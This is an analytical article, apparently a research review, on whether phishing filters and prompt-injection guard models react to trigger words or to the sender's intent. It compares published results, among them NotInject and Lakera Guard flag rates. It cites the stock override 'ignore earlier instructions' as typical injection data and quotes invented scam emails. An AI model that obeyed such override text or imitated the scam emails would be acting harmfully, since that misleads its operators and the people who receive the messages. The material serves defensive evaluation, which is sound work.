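# Keyword Reliance in Language-Model Classifiers: Do They Flag Words or Intent?

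## What keyword reliance means and how it can be tested

Text classifiers are programs that sort messages into classes such as "phishing" and "legitimate". Keyword reliance is the extent to which a classifier's verdict changes with the presence of particular words while the purpose of the message stays the same. The concept now applies to language models because organisations use them to screen email for phishing, block harmful requests to chatbots, and catch prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a language model follow an outsider's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023), a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines phishing as an email threat in which criminals try to get sensitive information from recipients by leading them to do something that benefits the attacker.

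Two invented emails show the difficulty. An IT department sends this one:

> Urgent: the payroll login page will be down from 6 pm to 8 pm tonight. Please save your work before then. You do not need to do anything else.

A thief posing as a manager sends this one:

> Hi Dana, are you around this afternoon? One of our suppliers has changed banks and I'd like to pass you the new details for Friday's payment. Thanks, Mark

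A filter that went by the words "urgent" and "login" would flag the IT notice and let the thief's note through. Calm messages like the thief's are common. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million business email compromise attacks in the first quarter of 2026. These attacks try to trick staff into making fraudulent payments or sending out documents. According to SC Media, 82% to 84% of them were generic openers such as "Are you at your desk?" Other attackers do borrow the vocabulary of IT departments. *High volume phishing campaign uses Microsoft 365 outage lures* (Jasmin, Armer and Kale, 2026) describes a campaign that targeted organisations in many sectors.

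The two emails differ in intent, meaning what the sender is trying to get the recipient or system to do and whether that would harm them. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025), in *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails*, use the word similarly, for what the attacker wants the recipient to do. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) prompts a model to write down the underlying intent of a request before labeling the request harmful or not. A reader has to infer intent from the request, the supposed sender and the circumstances, and the text is sometimes not enough, since a real Mark could have sent Dana the same note word for word.

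### Cues and shortcuts

A cue is any feature of a message that gives evidence about its class, whether or not it is decisive. Dawkins and Jacobs list 23 cues for human readers, including a sense of urgency, requests for sensitive information and mimicking a work process. By their definition, a cue may push the recipient to click or may reveal the attack. Readers respond to urgency in both ways. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), 52.4% of the comments that treated urgency or pressure as a point for or against an email were positive and 47.6% were negative.

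Urgent wording is real but weak evidence that a sender is malicious. *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications* (Hamid, Jha and Rahimi, 2026) scored 82,078 emails on lists of words for urgency, trust, greed and similar themes, then fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to the scores. A one-standard-deviation rise in urgency words multiplied the odds that an email was malicious by 1.26, compared with 2.02 for trust words. The paper notes that ordinary corporate mail is full of deadline reminders. Words from its fear and authority lists, such as "risk" and "department", were more frequent in legitimate mail.

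So it is reasonable for a classifier to give "urgent" some weight, depending on how often the word occurs in each class. The error is letting the word override the rest of the message. The IT notice above asks for nothing, contains no links and tells the reader that no further action is needed, so a filter that flags it has let one weak cue outweigh several stronger ones. "Urgent" is then a trigger word, meaning a word common in malicious examples that raises the chance of a flag even in harmless text. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks "how to kill a Python process?" Over-defense is flagging harmless text because it superficially resembles malicious text.

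A shortcut is a rule that works on the training or test data because of a correlation there and fails when the correlation breaks. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing when the shapes moved. If a classifier flags every message that contains "urgent", the word in the message is a cue and the classifier's rule is the shortcut.

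Some words are harder to place because they are part of the intent. Take an email that demands the recipient's password. Without the demand there may be no attack left, so a verdict that changes when the demand goes is correct. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give a way to sort such cases, using two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the true label would change if the feature changed, among examples that have both the feature and the label.
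- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither.

By these measures, "urgent" is nearly irrelevant to whether an email is phishing, because neither deleting it from a phishing email nor adding it to a maintenance notice changes what the message is. A demand for a password can have high necessity, but the word "password" has low sufficiency because it also appears in reminders to change a password through the usual settings page. Joshi and colleagues argue that even an ideal reader must use features of this kind, and that the error is to ignore everything else that matters. Phishing detectors make that error with requests for data. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025), most of the language models that mislabelled legitimate websites did so mainly because the sites asked for data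 or their content seemed inconsistent.

Deleting the word is therefore a poor test in the hard case. A tester has to keep the demand and change its context, which also introduces new features. Joshi and colleagues measured how large this side effect can be on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model can take a shortcut on this task by answering yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words. On sentence pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on one test set and 93.6% on another. Either score alone would have been a misleading measure of how much the model relied on the shortcut.

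### The kinds of classifier and their two errors

A prompted classifier is a general language model asked in plain words to label a text, with no further training. For example, Eilertsen and colleagues told each model that it was an email classifier and asked it to answer yes or no to whether the email was malicious, with a short justification. A fine-tuned classifier is a language model trained further on labelled examples of the task, so it can learn to rely on particular words from those examples as well as from its original training.

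A guard model is a separate, usually small, model that screens text before or after a main model handles it. *SalamahBench* (2026) compares three purpose-built guard models, Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard, with general models that check their own answers. The term describes a model's role, so a guard model can also belong to one of the other kinds. Many are fine-tuned classifiers. Karne (2026) notes in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that others reason over a written policy. Karne also lists probes, which companies now use in production. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text.

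A classifier can miss a malicious message or flag a harmless one. Recall is the share of malicious messages it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless messages it flags. The word-list model of Hamid and colleagues flagged 7,406 of 8,569 malicious emails, a recall of 86%, but it also flagged 3,628 of 7,847 legitimate ones, a false positive rate of 46%.

Recall is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate. Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Karne therefore set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts before comparing recall.

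### The four-cell test

To separate the effect of trigger words from the effect of intent, a tester needs malicious messages with and without the words, and harmless messages with and without them. Ordinary test data tend to contain few harmless messages with trigger words and few malicious messages without them. The two emails at the start of this section are an example of each.

The figures below are invented. They give the number of messages a classifier flags out of 100 in each cell.

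| | Trigger words present | Trigger words absent | Effect of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious intent | 95 | 60 | 35 points |
| Harmless intent | 30 | 2 | 28 points |
| Effect of intent | 65 points | 58 points | |

Within each row of the table, intent is fixed, and the trigger words raise the flag rate by 35 percentage points for malicious messages and 28 points for harmless ones. Within each column, the wording is fixed, and malicious intent raises the rate by 65 points when the words are present and 58 when they are absent. This classifier responds to both words and intent, but about twice as strongly to intent. A pure word filter would have flag rates of 100, 0, 100 and 0 percent, reading the table row by row, and a perfect judge of intent would have rates of 100, 100, 0 and 0 percent.

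Percentage points can understate how much trigger words affect honest senders. In the example, trigger words make a harmless message fifteen times as likely to be flagged, but a malicious one only about 1.6 times as likely. With 100 separate messages per cell, each of the two word effects has a margin of sampling error of roughly ten points either way, so the difference between 35 and 28 points is too small to interpret.

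If the messages in each row are the same texts with and without the trigger words, the table can also be used to answer Joshi and colleagues' two questions about the classifier's verdict instead of the true label. If adding trigger words also never removes a flag, 35 of the 95 flagged malicious messages (37%) would lose their flag without the words, and 28 of the 98 unflagged harmless messages (29%) would gain a flag with them.

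Test results can depend heavily on whether the prompts with and without trigger words are otherwise identical. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested guard models for prompt injection on harmless text. One of them, LakeraGuard, flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of a different harmless set that contained trigger words, a gap of 49 points. When they removed the trigger words from the second set, the rate fell only to 47.7%. The words therefore account for about 11 points, and most of the original gap must come from other differences between the two sets. For another guard, ProtectAIv2, the words account for 30 points of a 40-point gap. Li and colleagues also describe a useful control, a third version of each prompt with a neutral technical term inserted where the trigger word would go, since any odd insertion might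 disturb a classifier.

The columns need matching too. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) does this in its training data by pairing each harmful category with harmless counterparts that keep the topic and, where possible, the alarming vocabulary, and change only the purpose. Without such pairs, a low flag rate for calm malicious messages could mean either that the classifier depends on trigger words or that the text contains too little evidence, as with the note from "Mark".

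### Why ordinary accuracy misses the problem

Most test sets are samples of collected mail or prompts, in which wording and intent are correlated. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), a synthetic set of workplace emails, records how many of six signals each message contains, including links, urgent language and requests for personal information. Its legitimate emails tend to have low counts, and its phishing emails higher ones. Such data mainly fill two of the four cells, malicious messages with the keywords and harmless messages without them.

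On those two cells alone, the invented classifier gets 95 of 100 messages right in one and 98 of 100 in the other, for an accuracy of 96.5%. A rule that flags exactly the messages that contain a trigger word gets 100%, so accuracy would rank this word list above a classifier that mostly follows intent. With all four cells weighted equally, the classifier scores 81% and the word list scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

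Even on a more realistic mix of messages, the classifier and the word list differ little in accuracy, although they work in quite different ways. Suppose half the messages are malicious, and trigger words appear in 90% of the malicious ones and 10% of the harmless ones. The classifier then has a recall of 91.5%, a false positive rate of 4.8% and an accuracy of about 93%, compared with 90% for the word list.

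Hamid and colleagues trained a classifier on weighted counts of all the words in each email, with no information about word order. It reached 98.5% accuracy on a random split of the data, so a classifier can evidently score very high on this collection without following what a message asks for. Their separate word-list model, trained on five collections and tested on a sixth that held only phishing, caught only 29% of the emails. Geirhos and colleagues explain that when test data come from the same source as the training data, the correlation behind a shortcut holds in both, so no score on that test can show whether a classifier learned the shortcut or the intended rule. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reports that BERT-base, an early language model, lost more than 20% of its accuracy when the test data came from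 a different source than the training data.

Eilertsen and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini classified 97% of 100 emails correctly, and they concluded that detection by the larger models "extends beyond keyword spotting". That may be true, but they did not sort the emails by wording, so this accuracy is compatible with a wide range of effects from wording. Models also sometimes recognised legitimate messages as coming from the Enron archive, a well-known public collection. The researchers removed those messages because a model could classify them by recognising their source instead of judging intent.

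Other kinds of evidence measure different aspects of keyword reliance. Inserting or removing trigger words while keeping the intent the same measures the effect of those words. A paraphrase test measures the effect of wording as a whole by comparing verdicts on a message and on reworded versions with the same purpose. Attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME score how much each word contributed to a verdict. Probes show what information a model's activations hold, but not that the verdict depends on it. A model's own explanation is evidence only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it names what actually produced the verdict. Changing the instructions measures how much of the reliance comes from the operator's prompt. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), for example, compares a prompt that lists urgent language among its criteria with a minimal one.

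## Why training and examples teach models to use word cues

### One word as evidence

Suppose 1% of an organisation's mail is phishing, and "urgent" appears in 20% of phishing emails and 2% of legitimate ones. With these invented figures, 100,000 emails would divide as follows.

| | Contain "urgent" | Do not contain it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |

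The word's likelihood ratio is its frequency in phishing divided by its frequency in legitimate mail, here 20% divided by 2%, or 10. Seeing the word multiplies the odds of phishing by 10, from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. The table gives the same answer, since 200 of the 2,180 emails with the word are phishing.

A likelihood ratio of ten makes "urgent" a good cue, but a rule that flags every email containing it would be a poor filter. It would miss 800 of the 1,000 phishing emails, and about 91% of the emails it flagged would be legitimate. If an email also contained a second, independent cue with the same ratio, the probability that it was phishing would rise to about 50%. The increase would be smaller for words that usually occur together, such as "urgent" and "immediately", because the second mostly repeats the information in the first.

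Developers often train classifiers on equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails, which changes the starting odds to 1 to 1. An email containing "urgent" then has a 91% chance of being phishing. A classifier trained this way will give "urgent" far too much weight on ordinary mail unless the organisation using it adjusts its threshold.

### When a surface feature is enough

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its average error on labelled examples. The procedure rewards correct labels, however the model arrives at them. In their paper on prompt-injection defences, Li and colleagues give a condition under which a surface feature can be enough:

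I(surface feature; label) ≫ I(intent; label)

The surface feature could be whether a certain word appears or where a passage sits in the prompt. The symbol I stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. If half the training examples are attacks, the label carries one bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. A phrase found in every attack and in no harmless prompt would remove all of that uncertainty. In a balanced version of the example above, "urgent" would remove only about 0.07 bits, mainly because 89% of the emails do not contain it.

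Li and colleagues argue that if a model can minimise its training error using a surface feature alone, it may reject any prompt with that feature. They consider prompt-injection data especially prone to this. The attacks are mostly explicit demonstrations, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, and the data lack harmless prompts that resemble them, so training does not penalise a model that would reject such prompts.

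Taken literally, the condition is too strict. If annotators label every prompt correctly by its intent, intent determines the label, and no surface feature can carry more information about the label. The inequality makes more sense if "intent" means what the model can readily infer about intent from the text. A weaker condition would also be enough, in which the surface feature carries nearly as much information as intent and is easier to detect. Li and colleagues' own explanation supports this weaker condition, since they argue that training favours signals that are easy to detect and consistently predictive.

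Writing about earlier language models, Du and colleagues report that standard training favours simple features, and that reading-comprehension models picked up a shortcut in the first few training iterations. Further training may do little to replace such a rule. If a word rule gives the right label for all but 50 of 10,000 training emails, a model that has learned it is already 99.5% accurate, and only those 50 emails push it much towards using anything else. It might also memorise them individually. But Du and colleagues also found evidence that longer fine-tuning improves performance on unfamiliar data, so a model may still learn other rules later.

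### Experiments with planted words

Researchers have tested this account by planting a meaningless correlation in the training data and reversing it in the test data. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) removed the word "honestly" from Yelp reviews, then inserted it so that it appeared in none of the one-star reviews, 25% of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. After fine-tuning on these reviews, BERT predicted the correct rating for 63.4% of test reviews that followed the same pattern, but only 36.4% when the pattern was reversed. On a similar task with four emotions, its accuracy fell from 91.4% to 20.3%, which is worse than random guessing.

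The shortcut could also vary in wording. When Zhou and colleagues drew it from 15 expressions such as "to be honest", BERT's accuracy on the reviews still fell from 63.5% to 44.8%. In another version, they paired high ratings with country names and low ratings with city names. BERT's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 38.1%, even though the test used countries and cities that were absent from training. A classifier can evidently rely on a type of word as well as a particular word, so checking a fixed list of trigger words may understate the problem.

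Larger models were generally less affected, but not always. Zhou and colleagues scored the models by macro F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the classes, which runs from 0 to 1. With "honestly" planted in the reviews, reversing the pattern lowered Llama 2 7B's score from 0.51 to 0.47 and Llama 2 13B's from 0.72 to 0.16. On the emotion task, the 7B model's score fell more than the 13B model's. Weakening the planted correlation made the drops smaller in most cases.

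Ordinary datasets contain such correlations without anyone planting them. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, scored each word w for each label y with a quantity called local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Bihani and Rayz gave words high scores for a label if they often appeared with it and made it much more likely. They counted a prediction as shortcut-cued if the words that most influenced it were also among the top 5% for the predicted label. Across five fine-tuned models and eight datasets, between 51% and 97% of predictions met this definition. That range overstates the problem, because the definition also covers sensible evidence, such as "awesome" in a positive review. They acknowledge that some of these words are genuine cues, but they also show cases where the words led models to the wrong label.

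### Shortcuts from examples in the prompt

Instead of fine-tuning a model, many operators put a few labelled examples in its prompt. This method, called in-context learning, leaves the model's weights unchanged. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, found that models pick up shortcuts from prompt examples too. They gave six GPT-2 and OPT models four examples each and added an irrelevant word or sentence to the examples with one label. Then they added the same text to test items with the other label.

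On a film-review task, OPT-13B scored 96.0% with ordinary examples. Its accuracy fell by 20.6 percentage points with a planted word and by 33.7 points with the sentence "This is a shortcut." On a set of offensive and inoffensive social media posts, which is closer to a security task, the losses were 15.2 and 32.2 points. Planting the text only in the examples or only in the test items made little difference, so the losses came mainly from the text appearing in both. Marking one of eight examples was enough to cause a large drop.

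Tang and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that larger models were more prone to such shortcuts. On the film reviews, the planted word lowered the four OPT models' scores by 5.8, 0.8, 8.5 and 20.6 points, from smallest to largest. On product reviews, however, the planted sentence lowered the largest OPT model's score the least. The smallest GPT-2 model scored about 50% even with ordinary examples, so it had learned little from them.

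*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models, including GPT-4, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Its test collection, Shortcut Suite, covers six types of shortcut. Negation is the closest to keyword reliance, since models tend to treat words such as "not" as signs of contradiction. The researchers added a true but irrelevant statement, such as "and green is not red", to the second sentence, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the addition.

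| Prompt | GPT-4 | Gemini-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 85.6 → 54.3 | 76.2 → 53.1 |
| Three examples | 83.9 → 49.7 | 77.9 → 45.6 |
| No examples, step-by-step reasoning | 81.3 → 58.3 | 72.7 → 65.2 |
| Examples with step-by-step reasoning | 83.0 → 67.3 | 72.4 → 63.2 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss but did not remove it. Negation words were probably not the only cause, since strange additions seem to disturb the models regardless of wording. In a separate test, Yuan and colleagues added phrases without negation, such as "red is red", repeated five times, and GPT-4's accuracy with no examples in the prompt fell to 67.4%.

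The same study shows that examples can make a larger model worse. Some of its sentence pairs share all their words, but the second sentence does not follow from the first. Without examples, the three Llama 2 models all scored between 40% and 42% on these pairs. With three ordinary examples in the prompt, the 7B model scored 75.3%, the 13B model 48.5% and the 70B model 3.6%. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, relay the possible explanation that larger models are better at learning new rules from examples, including bad ones. This may also be why Du and colleagues reported the opposite for fine-tuning, where larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa coped better with unfamiliar data than smaller ones.

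All these tests used models released by 2024. Research from 2026 suggests that written reasoning does not by itself prevent shortcuts, though most of this research concerns tasks other than classifying messages. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on small arithmetic problems, some of which included a number that often gave away the answer. The models skipped the intermediate step more often on those problems. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes models that solved arithmetic problems in a fixed format but failed when the order of the statements changed. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) lists correlations between keywords and answers among the shortcuts in current training, and warns that a model can write plausible steps while relying on such shortcuts. It remains uncertain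 how strongly the reasoning models of late 2026 would follow a planted word when classifying messages.

### How email collections create the correlation

Phishing data already contain strong accidental correlations, so researchers seldom have to plant them. Researchers often take phishing and legitimate emails from different sources because companies rarely publish their email. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025) combined 2,500 phishing emails from the Nazario collection, dated 2015 to 2024, with 2,500 legitimate emails from the archive of Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. The Nazario emails come from Jose Nazario's personal inbox, according to *Phishing Codebook* (2024).

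The two halves of this dataset differ in period, industry and recipients as well as in intent. Any email in it that mentions Bitcoin or Office 365 must be phishing, because neither existed when Enron's staff were writing. Such a word would have an infinite likelihood ratio even though it isn't evidence of bad intent. Similarly, an Enron trader's name would mark an email as legitimate. Kuikel and colleagues removed HTML tags and special symbols, which eliminates some differences in format, but they kept the sender, subject and body. A fine-tuned BERT reached 98.55% accuracy on held-out emails. It may have learned to recognize phishing to some extent, but a model that could only tell Enron's emails from Nazario's would do just as well.

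This way of building datasets is common. *MeAJOR Corpus* (2025) notes that researchers often use Enron as a source of harmless mail, and *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) still lists both collections among its datasets. Drawing legitimate mail from more sources helps only partly. *SecureNet* (2024) describes a widely available version of the Nazario data that takes its legitimate mail from several spam-filtering collections. This makes the legitimate class more varied, but the latest of the dated collections is from 2008.

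A better remedy is to match the two classes. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* used ChatGPT 5.2 to write emails in pairs, one legitimate and one phishing, on the same subject and in a similar tone. It allowed some of the legitimate emails to contain links, generic greetings or deadlines. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) pairs difficult phishing patterns with nearly identical legitimate messages, so that a surface phrase no longer identifies the class.

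Even a careful dataset can introduce new shortcuts. The same pipeline adds random character errors to about a quarter of its phishing emails and a twelfth of its legitimate ones. These errors are therefore about three times as common in the phishing emails, so a model can learn to use them as a cue regardless of what the message asks for. Real attackers do disguise their text, so the cue may be useful, but the developers chose how strongly it predicts phishing in the training data. Their main test of generalisation uses 369 real phishing emails, so it would not show whether the model also flags legitimate mail with typing errors.

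### A benchmark with no alarming legitimate mail

A benchmark used only for testing can have the same problem. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) introduces PhishNChips, a benchmark of 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails, all with synthetic text. The rules for the legitimate emails excluded urgent language, requests for verification and prompts for credentials. Nearly all the legitimate emails greet the recipient by name and refer to earlier contact.

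In the four-cell test, this leaves the cell for harmless messages with trigger words almost empty. The benchmark therefore cannot measure how often a model would flag harmless messages such as payroll deadlines, requests to verify an account or password resets. Litvak argues that the personal greetings and references to earlier contact prevent a classifier from trivially separating the classes by content, but that follows only if the phishing emails contain them about as often as the harmless ones.

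The benchmark still shows errors that alarm words cannot explain. With a minimal instruction, the 11 models blocked an average of 23% of the legitimate emails, even though these were designed to contain no urgency or credential requests. Something else in the emails, or the models' general caution, must have caused these false alarms. The phishing half also includes 73 professionally written emails that avoid urgent language, which provide some evidence on how models handle calm malicious messages.

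### From a possible shortcut to an actual one

The mathematical argument shows that a word rule can be enough for low training error, but not that a particular model has learned one, since many rules can fit the same examples. In Li and colleagues' tests, a Mistral model fine-tuned with a defence called SecAlign flagged none of the harmless prompts containing trigger words. Yet it gave no usable answer to 90% of the harmless multiple-choice questions that came second in a prompt, compared with 1% of those that came first. The training had apparently taught it a shortcut based on position, which tests for trigger words alone would have missed.

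The argument also applies less directly to a classifier prompted without examples. Song and colleagues distinguish between shortcuts that models learn from examples in the prompt and "instinctive" shortcuts, which come from earlier training. In one example they describe, GPT-4 decoded simple letter-shift ciphers at least half the time for the three most common shifts but less than 3% of the time for the others. Label names and the order of the options can also bias a model's answers.

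Kuikel and colleagues' results before fine-tuning may show such a preference. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B labelled all 20 legitimate emails correctly but recognised only 40% and 30% of 20 phishing emails. The sample is small, but both models leaned towards "legitimate" without having trained on the dataset. A prompted model could also be biased towards particular words. Its earlier training probably included much security advice that lists urgency and requests for passwords as warning signs, and it may apply that advice too literally.

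## Tests that put suspicious words into harmless text

Ordinary test collections contain few harmless messages with trigger words, so some researchers write their own. Li and Liu (2024) noticed that ProtectAI v2, an open guard model, classified a programmer's question about ignoring a warning as an attack. In *InjecGuard*, they introduced NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words that often appear in prompt-injection attacks. Any prompt in the set that a model flags is a false positive.

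### Building NotInject

The researchers started from a collection of attacks and a collection of ordinary prompts. They ranked the words in each collection by frequency and calculated every word's difference in rank:

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

Here R_b is the word's rank in the ordinary prompts and R_m is its rank in the attacks, where rank 1 is the most frequent word. A word ranked 4,000th in ordinary prompts and 100th in attacks scores 3,900. The measure is biased towards rare words. A jump from 200th place to 20th scores only 180, though it usually reflects a much larger change in frequency than a jump from 10,000th to 8,000th, which scores 2,000.

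GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each word was especially frequent in malicious prompts, and three people with security expertise rated the remaining words from 1 (rarely) to 5 (frequently). The final list contained the 113 words with an average rating above 3.

GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 test sentences with one of these trigger words, 113 with two and 113 with three. The researchers had a model check the sentences for anything resembling an injection, then reviewed them by hand.

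This method finds words that look suspicious in general, so a guard could ignore most of them and still depend on other words. Li and Liu tested their own guard, InjecGuard, more directly by feeding it every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word cannot be an attack, so any entry the guard flagged revealed a bias.

### What a low score means

NotInject contains only harmless prompts, so a guard model that flags nothing scores 100% and one that flags everything scores 0%. All four open guard models in the study scored below 60%, which Li and Liu describe as close to the 50% expected from random guessing. That comparison is misleading because a score near 50% means only that a guard flagged about half the prompts. Three of the four scored below 6%, so they flagged more than 94% of the prompts, far more than random guessing would.

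Judging the models more fairly also requires their flag rates on attacks and on ordinary harmless text. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model flagged, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | NotInject | Ordinary harmless text | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fmops | 94.4 | 65.4 | 93.5 |
| Deepset | 94.7 | 65.9 | 91.5 |
| Prompt Guard | 99.1 | 73.2 | 97.1 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4 | 13.8 | 48.6 |
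| Lakera Guard | 12.4 | 9.1 | 53.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o | 13.3 | 9.2 | 79.1 |
| InjecGuard | 12.7 | 14.3 | 77.4 |

Fmops, Deepset and Prompt Guard did no better than chance at telling attacks from the harmless NotInject sentences, since they flagged the NotInject sentences slightly more often than attacks. Trigger words were probably not the only reason, because these guards also flagged between 65% and 73% of ordinary harmless text.

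ProtectAI v2's figures are almost as bad, but the one for attacks averages two very different results. It caught 88.5% of the attacks in PINT, a benchmark from the security company Lakera, but only 8.7% of those in BIPIA, where the attacker hides instructions in outside content. So it could distinguish PINT attacks from harmless sentences with trigger words fairly well, but not BIPIA attacks.

Llama Guard 3 had the best NotInject score but the lowest detection rate. GPT-4o, prompted to act as a classifier, balanced the two much better. InjecGuard came close, but the researchers had retrained it on extra harmless sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same prompt as the NotInject sentences. Some of InjecGuard's success may therefore come from having been trained on sentences in a similar style.

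### Taking the trigger words out

In their January 2026 experiment, Li and colleagues used the 113 NotInject sentences with three trigger words as the trigger-laden prompts. They took the ordinary prompts from PINT and another collection, WildGuard. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each of the five guard models flagged.

| Guard | Ordinary prompts | Three trigger words | Trigger words removed |
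|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| Fmops | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

As noted earlier, most of Lakera Guard's 49-point gap between the first two columns must come from other differences between the two sets of prompts. For example, GPT-4o-mini wrote all the NotInject sentences. Of the 113 with three trigger words, 41 are technical questions and 29 belong to a multilingual category that includes Chinese and Russian. PINT is entirely in English, so a guard that flags other languages more often would show a gap even if it ignored trigger words.

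Some of the ordinary prompts also contain trigger words. According to Lakera, PINT includes "hard negatives", which are harmless inputs with words or patterns that often appear in injections. These would make the gap smaller.

The removal test avoids these differences. Of the 113 sentences, ProtectAI v2 flagged about 61 with the words and 27 without them, so more than half of its false alarms depended on the words. Prompt Guard 2 went from 13 to 2, so nearly all of its few false alarms depended on them. Deepset went from 99 to 98, so its false alarms must have some other cause, such as the language, the topic or a general tendency to flag.

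Li and colleagues state that the removal test leaves a sentence's meaning unchanged, but that cannot always be true. Deleting "ignore" from a question about whether to ignore a warning leaves a broken sentence, which a guard might flag for being odd. This could help explain why ProtectAI v2 still flagged 24% of the sentences after the words were removed, compared with 14% of ordinary prompts. The totals could also hide sentences that were flagged only after the removal.

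### What the 2026 experiment supports

Li and colleagues conclude that inserting a single trigger word raises rejection rates by 40–50% in both guards and fine-tuned models, while neutral control words do not. Their results support a much narrower claim. Each test sentence contains three trigger words, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the sentences around those words instead of inserting a word into a finished prompt. Only ProtectAI v2 and Lakera Guard show gaps of about 40 to 50 points. The paper gives no figures for the neutral controls, so readers cannot check that part of the claim.

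The fine-tuned models were versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that developers had trained to resist injected instructions, using either StruQ or SecAlign. Li and colleagues asked these models, and the originals without either defence, whether each prompt was an injection attempt. The question mentioned malicious hackers, which may itself have made the models more likely to flag prompts.

For the guards, the paper calculates the gap between the flag rates on trigger-laden and ordinary prompts. For the fine-tuned models, the gap is the flag rate on trigger-laden prompts minus the original model's rate on those prompts. The table lists flag rates in percent and both kinds of gap in percentage points.

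| Model | Ordinary prompts | Three trigger words | Gap from its own ordinary rate | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 2.2 | 7.1 | +4.9 | n/a |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 0.7 | 12.4 | +11.7 | +5.3 |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 0.0 | 15.9 | +15.9 | +8.9 |
| Mistral, no defence | 0.9 | 2.7 | +1.8 | n/a |
| Mistral with StruQ | 11.0 | 15.0 | +4.0 | +12.4 |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −2.7 |

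The choice of baseline changes which model looks worst. Mistral with StruQ has the largest published gap, but it also flags 11% of ordinary prompts, so most of that gap reflects a general tendency to flag. Llama 3 with SecAlign has the largest gap when each model is compared with its own rate on ordinary prompts.

Both defences seem to have increased Llama's reliance on trigger words, but the numbers are small. Without a defence, Llama flagged 8 of the 113 sentences, compared with 14 with StruQ and 18 with SecAlign. SecAlign did not have this effect in Mistral.

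### Conflicting results for Lakera Guard

The two papers report different results for Lakera Guard. In 2024, it flagged 20.4% of the sentences with three trigger words. In the 2026 paper, it flagged 58.5% of what should be the same sentences, and 47.7% with the trigger words removed. Even that lower rate is more than twice the 2024 rate with the words included, so trigger words alone cannot explain the difference.

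Lakera Guard is a closed commercial service, so the company may have changed it between the tests, or the researchers may have used different settings. The rates also differ for two downloadable models, falling from 93.8% to 86.7% for Fmops and from 96.5% to 87.6% for Deepset. This suggests that the researchers also prepared the prompts or ran the models differently. ProtectAI v2's results were nearly identical in both tests.

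The conflict also affects the 49-point gap. For four of the five guards, the 2026 flag rates on ordinary prompts match those in the 2024 paper almost exactly, so Li and colleagues may have reused the older figures. If they did, and Lakera Guard changed in the meantime, the gap is between flag rates from two versions of the service.

That baseline averages two quite different rates. In 2024, Lakera Guard flagged 0.8% of the harmless prompts in PINT, its own developer's benchmark, and 17.4% of those in WildGuard. Using WildGuard alone as the baseline would have reduced the gap from 49 points to 41.

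### The number of trigger words

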